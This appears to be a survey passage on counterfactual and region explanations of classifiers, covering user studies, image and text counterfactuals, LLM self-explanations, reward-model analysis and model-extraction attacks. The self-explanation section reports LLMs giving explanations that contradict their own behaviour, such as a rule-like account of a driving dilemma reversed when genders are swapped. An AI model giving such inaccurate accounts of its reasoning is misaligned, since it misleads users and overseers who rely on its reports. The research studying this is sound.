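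Logic-based methods use more of the model's structure to prove that a region has no exceptions. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) does this for continuous regions of a neural network's input space. It uses Craig interpolation, which extracts from a solver's proof a condition under which the prediction can't change. The region this condition describes can have a more complicated shape than a box, which may fit the model better but be harder to read.

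*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) calculates the limits of a box directly instead of widening each range in steps, as one could with the explanations of Izza and colleagues. For each feature, it finds the nearest values above and below the query's value at which the prediction could change, while keeping the ranges it has already found.

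These proofs have no failure rate, but they are slow for large models and require access to the model's internals. A lender could prove that its region has no exceptions, but an outside auditor who can only query the model could at best show that exceptions are rare.

### Why more features make it worse

A box with low coverage of the feature space can still leave a person plenty of room to change each feature. If a box spans 80% of every feature's range, it fills 64% of the space with two features, 33% with five, and about 1.2% (0.8²⁰) with 20. To fill half the space with 20 features, it would have to span nearly 97% of every range.

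The number of random inputs needed to test a given box doesn't increase with the number of features, but finding a box gets harder because the samples become too sparse to show where the exceptions are. Havasi and colleagues report that if one samples the whole space and picks the largest box without a visible exception, almost every point in the box is usually an exception. Their method starts with the range for each feature alone, then combines small groups of features and tests the results. On an artificial problem, with the same settings, it took about 3 seconds for 10 features and 32 seconds for 30.

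With 30 features, the boxes were about 20 times as large as the largest box without exceptions, so they must have contained exceptions. They could still pass a test for 99% accuracy because the exceptions were in corners that take up very little volume. Only 15 of the features mattered in this problem, and lengthening 15 ranges by 22% each makes a box about 20 times as large.

The simplest remedy is to fix most of the features. If only two or three can vary, even the maximum-box problem becomes manageable, but the result applies only while the others stay fixed. Dandl and colleagues want methods to include sparsity constraints, which limit the features involved. A box that restricts each of 20 features to 80% of its range fills 1.2% of the space, while one that restricts only 5 of them and leaves the other 15 free fills 33%. Leaving features free works well when the model ignores them, but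 otherwise the box can include points that don't get the intended prediction.

Another remedy is to consider only the data. Real customers occupy a small part of the input space, so a box that fills 1.2% of the space may contain many of them. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* defines explanations that one can compute from a sample instead of the whole space, though their guarantees differ. Searching a sample can be much faster but may miss exceptions.

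## Do people understand regions better than points?

A region takes more work to compute and check than a point, so it should help people more. The most direct test is in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), where people who saw regions answered far more questions correctly than people who saw points. But some of the questions required information that only the regions contained, and a later experiment with a different task found much weaker effects.

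### An experiment with 252 people

VanNostrand and colleagues recruited 264 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the answers of the 252 who passed checks on attention and recall. Each participant played a loan applicant whom an algorithm had rejected. The algorithm was a random forest with only four features: the applicant's income, the co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the loan length.

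The explanations came from FACET, which the same research group had developed. A point explanation gave one value for each feature, such as an income of $854 a month. A region explanation gave a range, such as an income from $412 to $1,013. Participants saw one type or the other, either in a table, in sentences or on number lines, which made six groups. After some training, they answered four questions of each of these kinds, with an explanation on the screen:

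- Which of two changes is more likely to get this application approved, or would neither help?
- How likely is the algorithm to approve a new applicant with these values?
- You have changed your application and got the loan. Which feature, if it changed slightly, would be most likely to lose it for you?

The researchers measured confidence by counting how often participants chose "very likely" instead of "somewhat likely" in the four questions of the second kind. Participants also rated their own understanding by agreeing or disagreeing with five statements. This table shows the averages.

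| Measure | Points | Regions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 12 | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 25 | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Confident predictions, out of 4 | 1.31 | 2.17 |

All three differences were statistically significant, even with a strict threshold to allow for the eight hypotheses tested. The difference in correct answers was very large by the standards of such experiments, and people did better with regions on all three kinds of question. Regions took no longer to use than points. Presentation affected speed more, with people taking 6.0 minutes on average with number lines and 8.2 with sentences, but there was no clear difference in understanding. With number lines, regions did not make people more confident than points did.

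People who saw regions also said they trusted the algorithm's decisions more. The algorithm was the same for everyone, so the extra trust did not come from better decisions.

VanNostrand and colleagues found that participants who felt they understood more, or who were more confident, tended to give more correct answers, and took this as a sign that people could judge their own understanding. But their analysis pooled all the participants, and the region groups scored higher on all three measures. Some of the association would therefore appear even if nobody within a group could tell how well they were doing.

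### Judging by closeness or checking ranges

The participants also described how they had reached their answers. In the point groups, 45 of 125 people judged an application by how close it was to the recommended values. Only 14 of 127 did so in the region groups, where 59 checked whether the application's values fell within the ranges. The region groups also included 42 people who looked for the feature with the least "wiggle room" before it reached a limit.

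Judging by closeness can easily go wrong. Suppose the toy lender, which requires income plus twice savings to be at least 60, recommends an income of 50 with savings of 5. An applicant with an income of 49 and savings of 5 is close to this point, but scores 59 and doesn't get the loan. Another with an income of 60 and savings of 4 is farther away, but scores 68 and gets the loan.

Someone who checked the region "income at least 50 and savings at least 5" would be right about the first applicant but wrong about the second, who is outside the region but gets the loan. At least one participant seems to have assumed that everyone outside a region is refused, writing that an application that didn't fit all four ranges "would be rejected". The published scores don't show how often this assumption led to wrong answers.

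Regions also didn't explain why particular values were recommended, and 69 of 252 people across all the groups were confused about this. Some explanations recommended that applicants earn less or borrow more, and one person thought the lender might be trying to put people in debt. The confused participants often understood what they had to change, but they wanted a justification, which neither a point nor a region provides.

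### A better format or more information?

A region contains more information than any single point in it. This matters most for the third kind of question, which VanNostrand and colleagues wrote by altering an application to fit the explanation and then moving one feature close to the end of its approved range. Suppose this produced an income of $1,000. Someone who had seen the range from $412 to $1,013 would know that the income was $13 below the limit, but someone who had seen only $854 couldn't know whether the limit was $1,013 or $5,000.

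The low scores in the point groups suggest that this was a wider problem. The first kind of question had three possible answers and the third had four. In the second, half the applicants were approved, so guessing would be right half the time if "somewhat likely" and "very likely" both counted. Someone who guessed every answer would average 4.33 out of 12. The point groups averaged 5.46, only about one question more. The explanations probably didn't contain the answers, since it seems unlikely that people who had just completed a training exercise understood almost nothing about an explanation with four numbers.

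The experiment therefore doesn't show that a range is easier to understand than a single value. To test that, researchers would have to ask questions that both explanations can answer, or give the point groups the same limits in another form. A list of points spread across the region would have been a useful comparison, but no group saw one. The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so we can't tell how much the points helped.

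This distinction may not matter much to a lender. If applicants need to know how far they can stray from a target, a region shows them, and participants in this experiment could use one without spending more time. But the experiment covered one type of decision with only four features, and longer descriptions of regions would be harder to read. Participants also didn't have to carry out a plan over several months, which is when room for error would be most useful.

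### A second test, with house prices

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a replication. In this experiment, 236 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk estimated the prices of Dutch houses with the help of a random forest that used ten features. The researchers randomly split them into four groups, which each saw either no explanation, importance scores for each feature, a counterfactual point or a counterfactual region. The counterfactuals showed what would lower the model's valuation by 50,000. The regions came from the method of Maragno and colleagues, which three of the experiment's researchers had helped develop.

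In the first part, people saw 20 houses, each with the model's prediction and an explanation, and estimated the true price. Only the region group made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations. The point group's improvement was three-quarters as large and not quite significant (p = 0.079). The three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. According to the abstract, the results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations", but a significant result for one group and a nonsignificant result for another don't establish a difference between the two.

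Smaller errors in this part also don't necessarily mean that people understood the model. Its prediction was on the screen, and participants who relied on their own estimates later in the experiment tended to make larger errors than the model, so someone could do better just by staying closer to the prediction. The third part gives this idea some support. People decided for each of 30 houses whether to use the model's estimate or their own. The region group chose the model more often than the group without explanations when all ten features were visible, but the groups relied on it about equally when three were hidden.

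The model was fairly accurate, so relying on it was usually sensible. Röber and colleagues did not vary its accuracy, so their experiment can't show whether regions would also have made people trust an inaccurate model.

The second part was the better test of understanding. For another 20 houses, participants guessed what the model would predict before seeing the prediction and explanation. The groups, including the one without explanations, did not differ significantly.

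The two experiments may have had different results because regions help people look up facts about the case in front of them, but people don't learn much from them about how the model treats other cases. VanNostrand and colleagues' participants could consult an explanation while they answered, whereas Röber and colleagues' participants had to remember what they had learned from earlier ones. But the house-price task was also harder, with more features, and each region covered only a tenth of the range of the features that could vary. People may learn little more from such a narrow region than from a point at its centre.

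### Earlier evidence on ranges and rules

Röber and colleagues mention an older experiment in which Lucic and colleagues explained a model's large errors by giving the ranges of important features that would make its prediction reasonable. Participants got about 81% of the tasks right, but there was no control group, so we can't tell how much the ranges helped.

Another earlier experiment, reported in *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022), compared contrastive rules, which resemble regions, with contrastive examples, which resemble points. People who saw rules reported a better understanding of the system than people who saw no explanation. Neither rules nor examples improved people's predictions of what the system would do, and people tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong. These results are less encouraging for regions than those of the loan experiment,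 and similar to those for house prices.

The evidence that points help is also uneven. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) describes the results of user tests of counterfactuals as mixed and sometimes inconclusive. It suggests that other factors may matter more, such as how well people know the subject and whether the features are categories or numbers. VanNostrand and colleagues cite a study of automated drink-driving assessments in which people understood counterfactuals better when they involved categories. If people find numbers harder, a range might help by showing where the important values begin and end, or it might just give them more numbers to interpret.

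### One example or 23

A list of points can also convey more than a single point. Bove (2023), in *Designing and evaluating explanation user interfaces for complex Machine Learning systems*, tested this in a Paris laboratory with people who knew little about AI or finance. Participants read about a graphic designer whose loan application a model had rejected. One group saw a single counterfactual, another saw 23 generated by DiCE, and a third saw the same 23 with feasibility ratings and tools for sorting and filtering them. Bove analysed answers from 109 of the 112 participants, about 36 in each group.

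Bove compared one example with many using seven questions about a counterfactual that all three groups had seen. This comparison was fairer than the loan experiment with regions because people with one example had the information they needed to answer. The table gives average scores, followed by the number of people whose written comments fell into each category.

| | One example | 23 examples | 23 examples with tools |
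|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 7 | 4.16 | 5.14 | 5.0 |
| Satisfaction | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Added reasons of their own | 21 | 15 | 11 |
| Found the explanation complex | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Combined different examples | not applicable | 8 | 7 |

Both groups with 23 examples gave significantly more correct answers than the group with one. Since the extra examples weren't needed to answer the questions, they may have helped people grasp what a counterfactual is. With a single example, 11 participants felt they had received no explanation, compared with two in each of the other groups. When people see several examples together, they may find it easier to recognize that each one illustrates what the model would accept.

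The effect on satisfaction was less clear. Several examples led to significantly higher satisfaction than a single example only when people also had the tools. In the abstract of the published version, *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users* (2023), Bove and colleagues report that several examples improved both understanding and satisfaction, but don't mention that the satisfaction result depended on the tools. The tools did not improve understanding, although ten people who had them could pick out the most feasible examples, compared with four who had only the list.

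Fifteen people thought they should combine changes from different examples. One of them wanted Swann to borrow less, find a new job and wait ten years, although each change came from a separate example. At the toy lender, someone who made this mistake with "an income of 50" and "savings of 10" would reach a score of 70, though she needed only 60. She would get the loan, but either change alone would have been enough. With a less regular model, making both changes might not get her the loan.

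A region that covers several features can lead to the opposite mistake. An application has to meet every range, but some of VanNostrand and colleagues' participants treated the number of ranges it met as a measure of how likely it was to succeed. Nobody has yet shown which mistake is more common, since Bove did not test regions and VanNostrand and colleagues did not test lists. Bove also did not test a list shorter than twenty-three examples. Three or four would be quicker to read and might bring most of the benefit with less confusion.

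### Nearest points in a learning game

If a lender gives only one point, where that point lies can affect how much people learn. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) compared nearest counterfactuals with plausible ones in a game about feeding aliens. Players chose up to six leaves of each of five plants, and the number of aliens grew or shrank depending on the mixture. Only three plants mattered, because plant 2 made the aliens multiply, but only with certain amounts of plant 4 or plant 5.

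The game had 12 rounds. After every second round, players saw what they could have fed the aliens to get a better result. Half the players saw the nearest mixture that would have worked better, and the other half saw a plausible one, meaning a better mixture that appeared in the model's training data. Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible mixtures to help more because they would show players what the data looked like.

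Instead, players who saw the nearest mixtures had significantly more aliens in the last two rounds, although the difference over the whole game was not significant. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that smaller changes may be easier for players to compare with their own choice, or may give them a motivating sense of having just missed. Unlike a point deep inside the favourable area, a nearest point also shows roughly where the prediction changes, which is some of the information that a region's edges provide.

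This is the best experimental support here for the usual nearest point, but it compares that point only with another single point. The evidence is also rather fragile. Kuhl and colleagues excluded 26 of the 100 players for reasons such as inattention or repeating the same answers, 10 from the nearest group and 16 from the plausible group. The nearest group was no better at naming the plants that mattered, and only the plausible group did so significantly more often than chance. Players who saw nearest points may have become better at the game without being able to say why.

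### Liking an explanation and understanding it

The two groups of players rated the helpfulness and usability of their explanations almost identically, even though one group ended up with more aliens. Other experiments have found similar gaps between how people perform and what they report. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes a study by Wang and Yin in which counterfactuals made people better at predicting an AI's decisions but did not reliably make them more confident. Even so, most of the recent evidence on semifactuals consists of ratings or preferences.

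Kenny and Huang showed 15 people three loan applications that a bank had accepted and three it had refused. For each application, participants saw a semifactual from S-GEN and a counterfactual from DiCE, and rated how useful each was from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings.

| Decision | Semifactual | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Loan accepted | 3.60 | 2.33 |
| Loan refused | 2.60 | 4.53 |

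Both differences were significant, as expected if semifactuals suit favourable decisions and counterfactuals suit refusals. But Kenny and Huang let people decide what "useful" meant, and acknowledge that they measured no benefit beyond these ratings.

A counterfactual can also be more useful to a successful applicant than one would expect from its rating of 2.33, because it shows her a change that would get her rejected. A region could show her both how much she can give up and where she has to stop. Kenny and Huang did not test regions, so their results don't show whether people would prefer a region to a single semifactual.

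Aryal and Keane adapted this design for two studies in 2026, each with 15 new participants and 32 loan scenarios. In the first, people chose between a plain semifactual and one that also named a hidden feature, with words such as "as you have a fair credit score". They judged the longer version more useful in 69% of choices about accepted loans and 80% of choices about refused ones.

The reported p-values, below 0.0001, seem to treat every choice as independent, although each person made 16 choices for each outcome. With only 15 people, a few who consistently liked longer explanations could have had a large effect. The study also didn't include explanations with an irrelevant or false reason, so people may have recognised that the hidden feature mattered, or they may just have liked being given a reason. This matters because the method can name a feature that has very little influence on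 the decision.

The second study compared semifactuals that Aryal and Keane's method rated good with ones it rated bad, this time without naming the hidden feature. People preferred the good ones in 69% of choices about accepted loans and 81% of choices about refused ones. Aryal and Keane suggest that people may have sensed that another feature was at work. A simpler explanation is that the good semifactuals also described larger changes to the feature people could see. Someone could find "even if you asked for $65,000" more informative than "even if you asked for $30,000" without sensing anything about credit scores.

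## Can predictions about images and text be explained by a set of alternatives?

Researchers can explain predictions about images and text with a set of alternatives, but they have to describe the set in terms people understand, such as the colour of someone's hair or the politeness of an answer. The range "income at least 50" helps the toy applicant because she knows what an income is and can picture herself earning 55. An image classifier's features are usually the brightness values of single pixels, and a range such as "pixel 412 between 30% and 60%" would tell most people nothing useful.

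### Boxes of pixels and words

A box around a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit needs 784 ranges, one for each pixel. Each pixel can vary independently of its neighbours, so if the ranges are wide, most of the images inside the box are random speckle, unrecognisable as a digit. If the ranges are narrow, every image inside looks almost exactly like the query.

*VeriX* (2022) introduced a way to draw such a box, which makes it easier to read. The method finds pixels that can vary by a set amount without changing a neural network's prediction, as long as the other pixels stay fixed. For an image that the network classified as a 0, the researchers coloured each pixel by whether it could vary by 100%, 10% or only 5%, and the shape of the 0 appeared in the colours. When they set the amount at 1%, every pixel could vary, so the explanation no longer singled out any pixels. The coloured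 picture shows where the network is sensitive, but not what would have to change for it to predict a 6.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example of a small colour photograph in which each free pixel can vary by 16/255, or about 6% of its range. A proof that such small changes can't alter the prediction may be useful against tampering, but as an "even if" explanation it is about as informative as telling the toy applicant that an income of 41 wouldn't have been enough.

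With text, a box would list the allowed words at each position. Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative. "Very good" and "not bad" are both positive, but any box that contains them also contains "very bad" and "not good", which are negative. The effect of a word depends too much on the words around it for a separate list at each position to work.

### One altered image, several, or a direction

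A nearest-point search over pixels doesn't work well either, because it tends to change the prediction with differences that people can't see (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025, *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*). Many methods therefore use a generative model, a network that can turn a list of numbers into a realistic image. The possible lists form its latent space. These methods change the numbers until the classifier's prediction changes, and the generative model turns the new numbers into an image. PIECE worked in a similar way, and newer methods such as *LeapFactual* (2025) still typically explain a prediction with one altered image.

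A single realistic image can still be a poor explanation. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that stops labelling a person as blond if their hair gets darker or if they gain a beard. Someone who saw only the image with darker hair would conclude that the classifier worked properly, and would not learn that it wrongly responds to beards.

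Bender and colleagues' method finds both by generating one counterfactual, blocking the changes it made and searching again. If the first counterfactual removes a man's bow tie, the next has to leave the bow tie alone and might remove his hat. The method then groups similar changes and ranks the groups. In their experiments, however, it generated only one or two counterfactuals per image, because few distinct ones could be found. The classifiers may have relied on only one or two things in each picture, or the search may have missed others. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) also generates varied counterfactuals for natural and medical images, but it uses existing generative models, which avoids training one for each dataset.

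DiVE, as *XposedMIA* (2026) describes it, searches for several changes together and rewards them for being different, much as DiCE does with tables. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) gives a more systematic way to build a list, with one image for each component of the latent space. It approximates the classifier by a linear score, w·z, where z is the image's position in latent space and the prediction changes at zero. To change the prediction through component k alone, it moves the image along that component's direction, v_k, by this amount:

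−2(w·z) / (w·v_k)

The new score is −w·z, so the altered image is as far past the boundary as the original was short of it. If the score is 3 and one unit of the component adds 1.5, the image has to move −4 units along that component. If one unit adds only 0.1, it has to move −60 units, which could easily take it outside the range where the generative model produces realistic images. Using every component can therefore produce some unrealistic images.

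A direction in latent space describes more alternatives than a short list, because it includes every image along it. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (2022) shows rows of images in which an attribute gradually strengthens or weakens. In *Global Counterfactual Directions*, Sobieski and Biecek (2024) used only one image and black-box access to a classifier to find directions that can change its decision across a whole dataset. Such a direction is the image equivalent of GLOBE-CE's shared direction for a group of applicants.

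The viewer still has to work out what a row of pictures has in common. If a face gets older and greyer from left to right, the row doesn't show which of the two changed the prediction. Goldwasser and Hooker address this by scoring how much each named attribute changes and combining the scores over many images. The result is easy to read, but the method requires a dataset in which somebody has already described the images. Ranges for the latent numbers would have the same problem as ranges for pixels, unless each number controlled one thing that people could recognise.

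### Putting the alternatives into words

Some recent methods describe the alternatives in words. Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, explain why a classifier labels a photograph as private. Their method, DeX, uses one model to describe the photograph and another to reduce the description to tags. It then tests whether removing each combination of up to three tags (175 combinations for ten tags) changes the prediction. From the combinations that change the prediction, DeX takes those with the best compromises between closeness and the classifier's confidence, and picks the three that differ most. For a photograph of a driver's licence, the explanations include "license" and "woman, issuing agency".

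This list of alternatives is short and readable, but DeX removes the licence only approximately, by subtracting the tag's direction from the numbers that represent the photograph, and it doesn't produce a new photograph. Removing "baby", for example, also makes a picture less similar to "one year old". The classifier might respond differently to a real photograph of the same scene without the licence.

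For text, many methods generate a single altered version. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model rewrites a text and uses feedback to try again if a classifier's label for it hasn't changed. With the language model Qwen3-32B and written feedback, this changed the label for 98% of film reviews and 73% of news articles, compared with 68% and 16% for a method that asks once. But the rewritten news articles were less similar to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.54 versus 0.86 for the other method.

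*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest summary of a set of alternatives. The paper's program, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a language model, and an investigating model then runs 5 to 15 experiments with edited prompts. In one case, the model Gemma 3 wrote in 26 of 30 responses that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The code called the two parameters "max" and "min". After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 responses.

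CHIVE's summary was that names suggesting a range, such as "upper" and "lower", trigger the error, while neutral names, such as "multiplier" and "offset", suppress it. In effect, this describes a semifactual region and a counterfactual region. It is far more useful than the single counterfactual "if the names were a and b", which could mean that short names prevent the error. But the regions have no exact boundaries, and a handful of experiments can't rule out exceptions. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the summaries to be partly wrong, and use only the measured results of the edits to evaluate other methods.

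### Asking a language model about itself

Asking the model what would have changed its answer would be simpler. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three prediction tasks: whether a person's income exceeds $50,000, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each case had two to four features, written out as text. The seven models were Gemma 2, Llama 3.3, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3.

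The researchers used tabular data because nobody can search every possible sentence for the nearest counterfactual. With tabular data, they could collect each model's prediction for every combination of features, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, and look up the nearest counterfactual. They asked each model to revise a case so that its answer would change, and separately asked for the smallest such revision. This table averages the results over the seven models. "Excess distance" is how much farther the valid revisions were from the original than the nearest counterfactual was, as a share of the greatest possible distance.

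| Task | Any revision: valid | Excess distance | Smallest revision: valid | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 13% | 36% | 2% |
| House prices | 96% | 36% | 20% | 3% |
| Heart disease | 98% | 36% | 27% | 2% |

When the models could make any revision, they nearly always changed their answer, but their revisions were often extreme. Asked for a house it would value above $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest one possible, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. Readers can learn almost nothing from such an example about where the model's boundary is. When asked for the smallest revision, the models usually changed too little to alter their answer. They found the exact nearest counterfactual only 15% of the time.

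o3 got every question right in a separate test of measuring distance, so an inability to do this can't be the whole explanation. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning transcripts and found no attempt by the model to predict its own answers. Telling the model to do so raised validity on the house-price task only from 21% to 23%. One could build a box directly from the recorded predictions for a table this small, without using the self-explanation.

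*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with ordinary text. Ten Llama and Qwen models tried to change their own answers by editing film reviews and passages used to test logical inference. On the reviews, the success rate rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, averaged over three ways of prompting. Across all the tests, doubling a model's size was associated with an increase of about 12 percentage points in the success rate.

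The edits stayed fairly close to the originals, but they weren't necessarily minimal. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" is a small edit, but it probably goes far past the boundary between a negative and a positive review. The results are therefore compatible with those from 2025, when the models also did well if they were allowed to overshoot the boundary.

A model may be better at describing its behaviour in general than at finding one exact point. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions and explain their answers. Other models then predicted how each would answer a similar question that differed in at most two features, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

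(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 84% delivers 20% of the possible improvement. The measured figures, from 7,000 pairs of questions, ranged from 11% to 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also helped human participants, but the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions.

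In the test with 18 models, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predicting model to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve, which contradicted an explanation that had sounded like a general rule.

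It isn't clear whether models have special knowledge of themselves. In the same experiments, models' explanations of themselves helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. But Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how prompt edits would change their own behaviour, and a different model trained on the same data did equally well.

### Thirty altered answers for one comparison

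A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, so its scores affect what the language model learns. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) explain why a reward model scores one answer above another. They use GPT-4o to rewrite both answers along 15 attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness, politeness and length. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words, then rewrites the text around them to make the preferred answer worse or the rejected one better.

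This gives 30 altered answers. Those that reverse the preference are counterfactuals, and the rest are semifactuals. On two datasets of short conversations, the method found counterfactuals for both answers in 69% and 80% of comparisons. On a third, with much longer answers, it did so in only 33%, but the other methods tested never exceeded 26%.

A set of counterfactuals can reveal differences between two reward models that prefer the same answer. In one example, both models preferred an answer that withheld private information about a phone number's owner. Rewriting the answer to be less careful with sensitive information reversed both preferences, so this counterfactual alone would suggest that both depended on privacy. But the first model's preference also reversed when the answer became less polite, less relevant or less assertive, while the second model's did not. Jiang and colleagues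 conclude that the second model's preference had a more trustworthy basis.

The semifactuals revealed a different fault. One reward model gave a higher score to a refusal to help with betting on dog fights after GPT-4o rewrote it to be ruder. The rewrite did not change which answer the model preferred, so a search for counterfactuals would have discarded it. Jiang and colleagues then collected 110 answers to which GPT-4o had added "the hell", as in "What the hell do you mean?" Three small reward models preferred the rude version 51% to 75% of the time, and two larger ones preferred it 30% and 15% of the time.

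They also calculate how often each attribute reverses a model's preference across many comparisons, which condenses thousands of rewrites into 15 numbers for each kind of answer. On a dataset about harmful requests, one model was especially sensitive to harmlessness. It was the only one of the three models trained on that dataset, which suggests that the numbers measure something real.

These summaries are readable because the researchers chose the attributes in advance, but a reward model's score may depend on something that isn't on the list. A rewrite can also change more than the intended attribute, for example by making an answer longer as well as more helpful. Instead of using a fixed list, *RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes reasons by comparing high-scoring and low-scoring answers, then rewrites answers to test whether each reason affects the score.

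## When is a single point the better answer?

A single point is the better answer when someone wants to know whether a particular change would be enough, or when one example can prove something about the model. Its defenders can also argue that it is shorter than a region, reveals less of the model, commits the lender to less and satisfies the law, but these arguments hold only in some cases.

### A target that fits in one sentence

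The toy lender requires income plus twice savings to be at least 60. It can tell its applicant, who has an income of 40 and savings of 5, "If your income were 50, we would approve the loan." If the lender used fifty features and only one had to change, this explanation would still contain one number. A box with a lower and an upper limit for each feature would contain a hundred numbers, and she would have to stay within all the limits, even on features she never meant to change.

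A single point is also enough for someone who has already settled on a plan, such as taking a job with a known salary. If the feature to change is yes-or-no, such as having a degree, a range adds nothing because there is only one other value.

But a region doesn't have to restrict every feature. "An income of at least 50 would be enough if your savings don't fall" is about as short as the point. In general, a region takes about as few words to describe as a point when it restricts only a few features and only one end of each range matters.

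A short region also has to be reliable near its edges. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) describes a method for finding factual regions that use as few features as possible. Anchors requires a rule to be accurate on average, but this method requires it to be accurate at every value in the range. Suppose the toy lender refuses a man with an income of 15, and every combination of incomes up to 100 and savings up to 20 is equally common. A rule that mentions only income and has to be right 95% of the time on average can cover all incomes up to 31, but it would mislead many people near that limit, since the lender approves more than a quarter of those who earn exactly 31. If the rule has to be right 95% of the time at every income, it can only cover incomes up to 22.

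### What a counterfactual gives away

Someone who collects enough counterfactuals can rebuild the model. A competitor might do this to avoid the cost of developing one. An applicant might do it to estimate her chances before she applies. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) count this as a possible benefit in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, because applying for a credit card can lower a person's credit score.

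One counterfactual can be enough to reveal a whole linear model. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that this depends on the distance measure. By straight-line distance, the toy applicant's nearest approved input is an income of 42 with savings of 9. The shortest route to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the changes of 2 in income and 4 in savings show that savings count twice as much as income. Since 42 + 2 × 9 = 60, an attacker can work out that the model approves anyone whose income plus twice their savings is at least 60.

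If the lender instead measures distance by adding up the changes, each scaled by its feature's typical spread, it will answer "an income of 50", which reveals a point on the boundary but not the boundary's slope. For measures like this one, Otto and colleagues give a procedure that normally needs p + 1 counterfactuals for a model with p features, or 51 for fifty features. Building a margin for error into the counterfactuals doubles the number of queries, even if the attacker knows the size of the margin. This is weak protection, because the extra queries need to return only the model's decision, which a refused applicant already knows.

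*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) describes an attack that can copy decision trees and random forests exactly. The attacker asks for the counterfactual nearest to the centre of the input space, splits the space along the features on which the two inputs differ, and repeats this in each part. The lender with three small trees has thresholds of 45 and 55 for income and 8 for savings. It approves the central input, an income of 50 with savings of 10, and the nearest refused input has an income just under 45. The attacker splits the space at 45 and asks for a counterfactual in the lower part. The lender refuses everyone there, so no counterfactual exists and the attacker has finished with that part.

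In tests on decision trees, this attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than an older exact method, which also required knowledge of the leaf each input fell into. But the attack requires a service that searches for the nearest counterfactual within any region the attacker chooses, and a lender has no reason to offer that.

In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) trained copies of neural networks on the networks' predictions and one counterfactual per query. The table shows how often the copies agreed with the originals on test data. The last column gives the results for copies trained on predictions alone.

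| Dataset | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | Predictions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 92% | 94–95% | 81% (8,059 queries) |
| Reoffending | 90–91% | 92–94% | 71–85% (1,192 queries) |
| Credit-card default | 98% | 98–99% | 89% (4,948 queries) |

The comparison probably exaggerates how much the counterfactuals helped, because the copies in the last column seem to have learned very little. They were right for 76% of people in the income data and 78% in the credit-card data, about what one would get by giving everyone the more common label. The attackers in the table also had realistic records to use as queries. When attackers had to make up random records for the income model, their copies agreed with it only 84% to 86% of the time, even after 1,000 queries.

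More features can make copying much harder. Dissanayake and Dutta study models whose approved area is convex, so a straight line between any two approved inputs stays inside it. Each nearest counterfactual gives a flat surface that touches the area's boundary. With n counterfactuals and d features, the copy's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−2/(d−1)). Halving the error therefore takes twice as many counterfactuals with 3 features and about a thousand times as many with 21.

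*DualCF* (2022) suggests two possible defences, watching for suspicious queries and giving counterfactuals in one direction only. But Dissanayake and Dutta designed an attack that needs counterfactuals only for refused applicants. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that the queries in their attack look like ordinary ones and that an attacker can spread them over several accounts. A bank that checks its applicants' identities is presumably harder to attack than an online service, since 250 explanations would require 250 applications.

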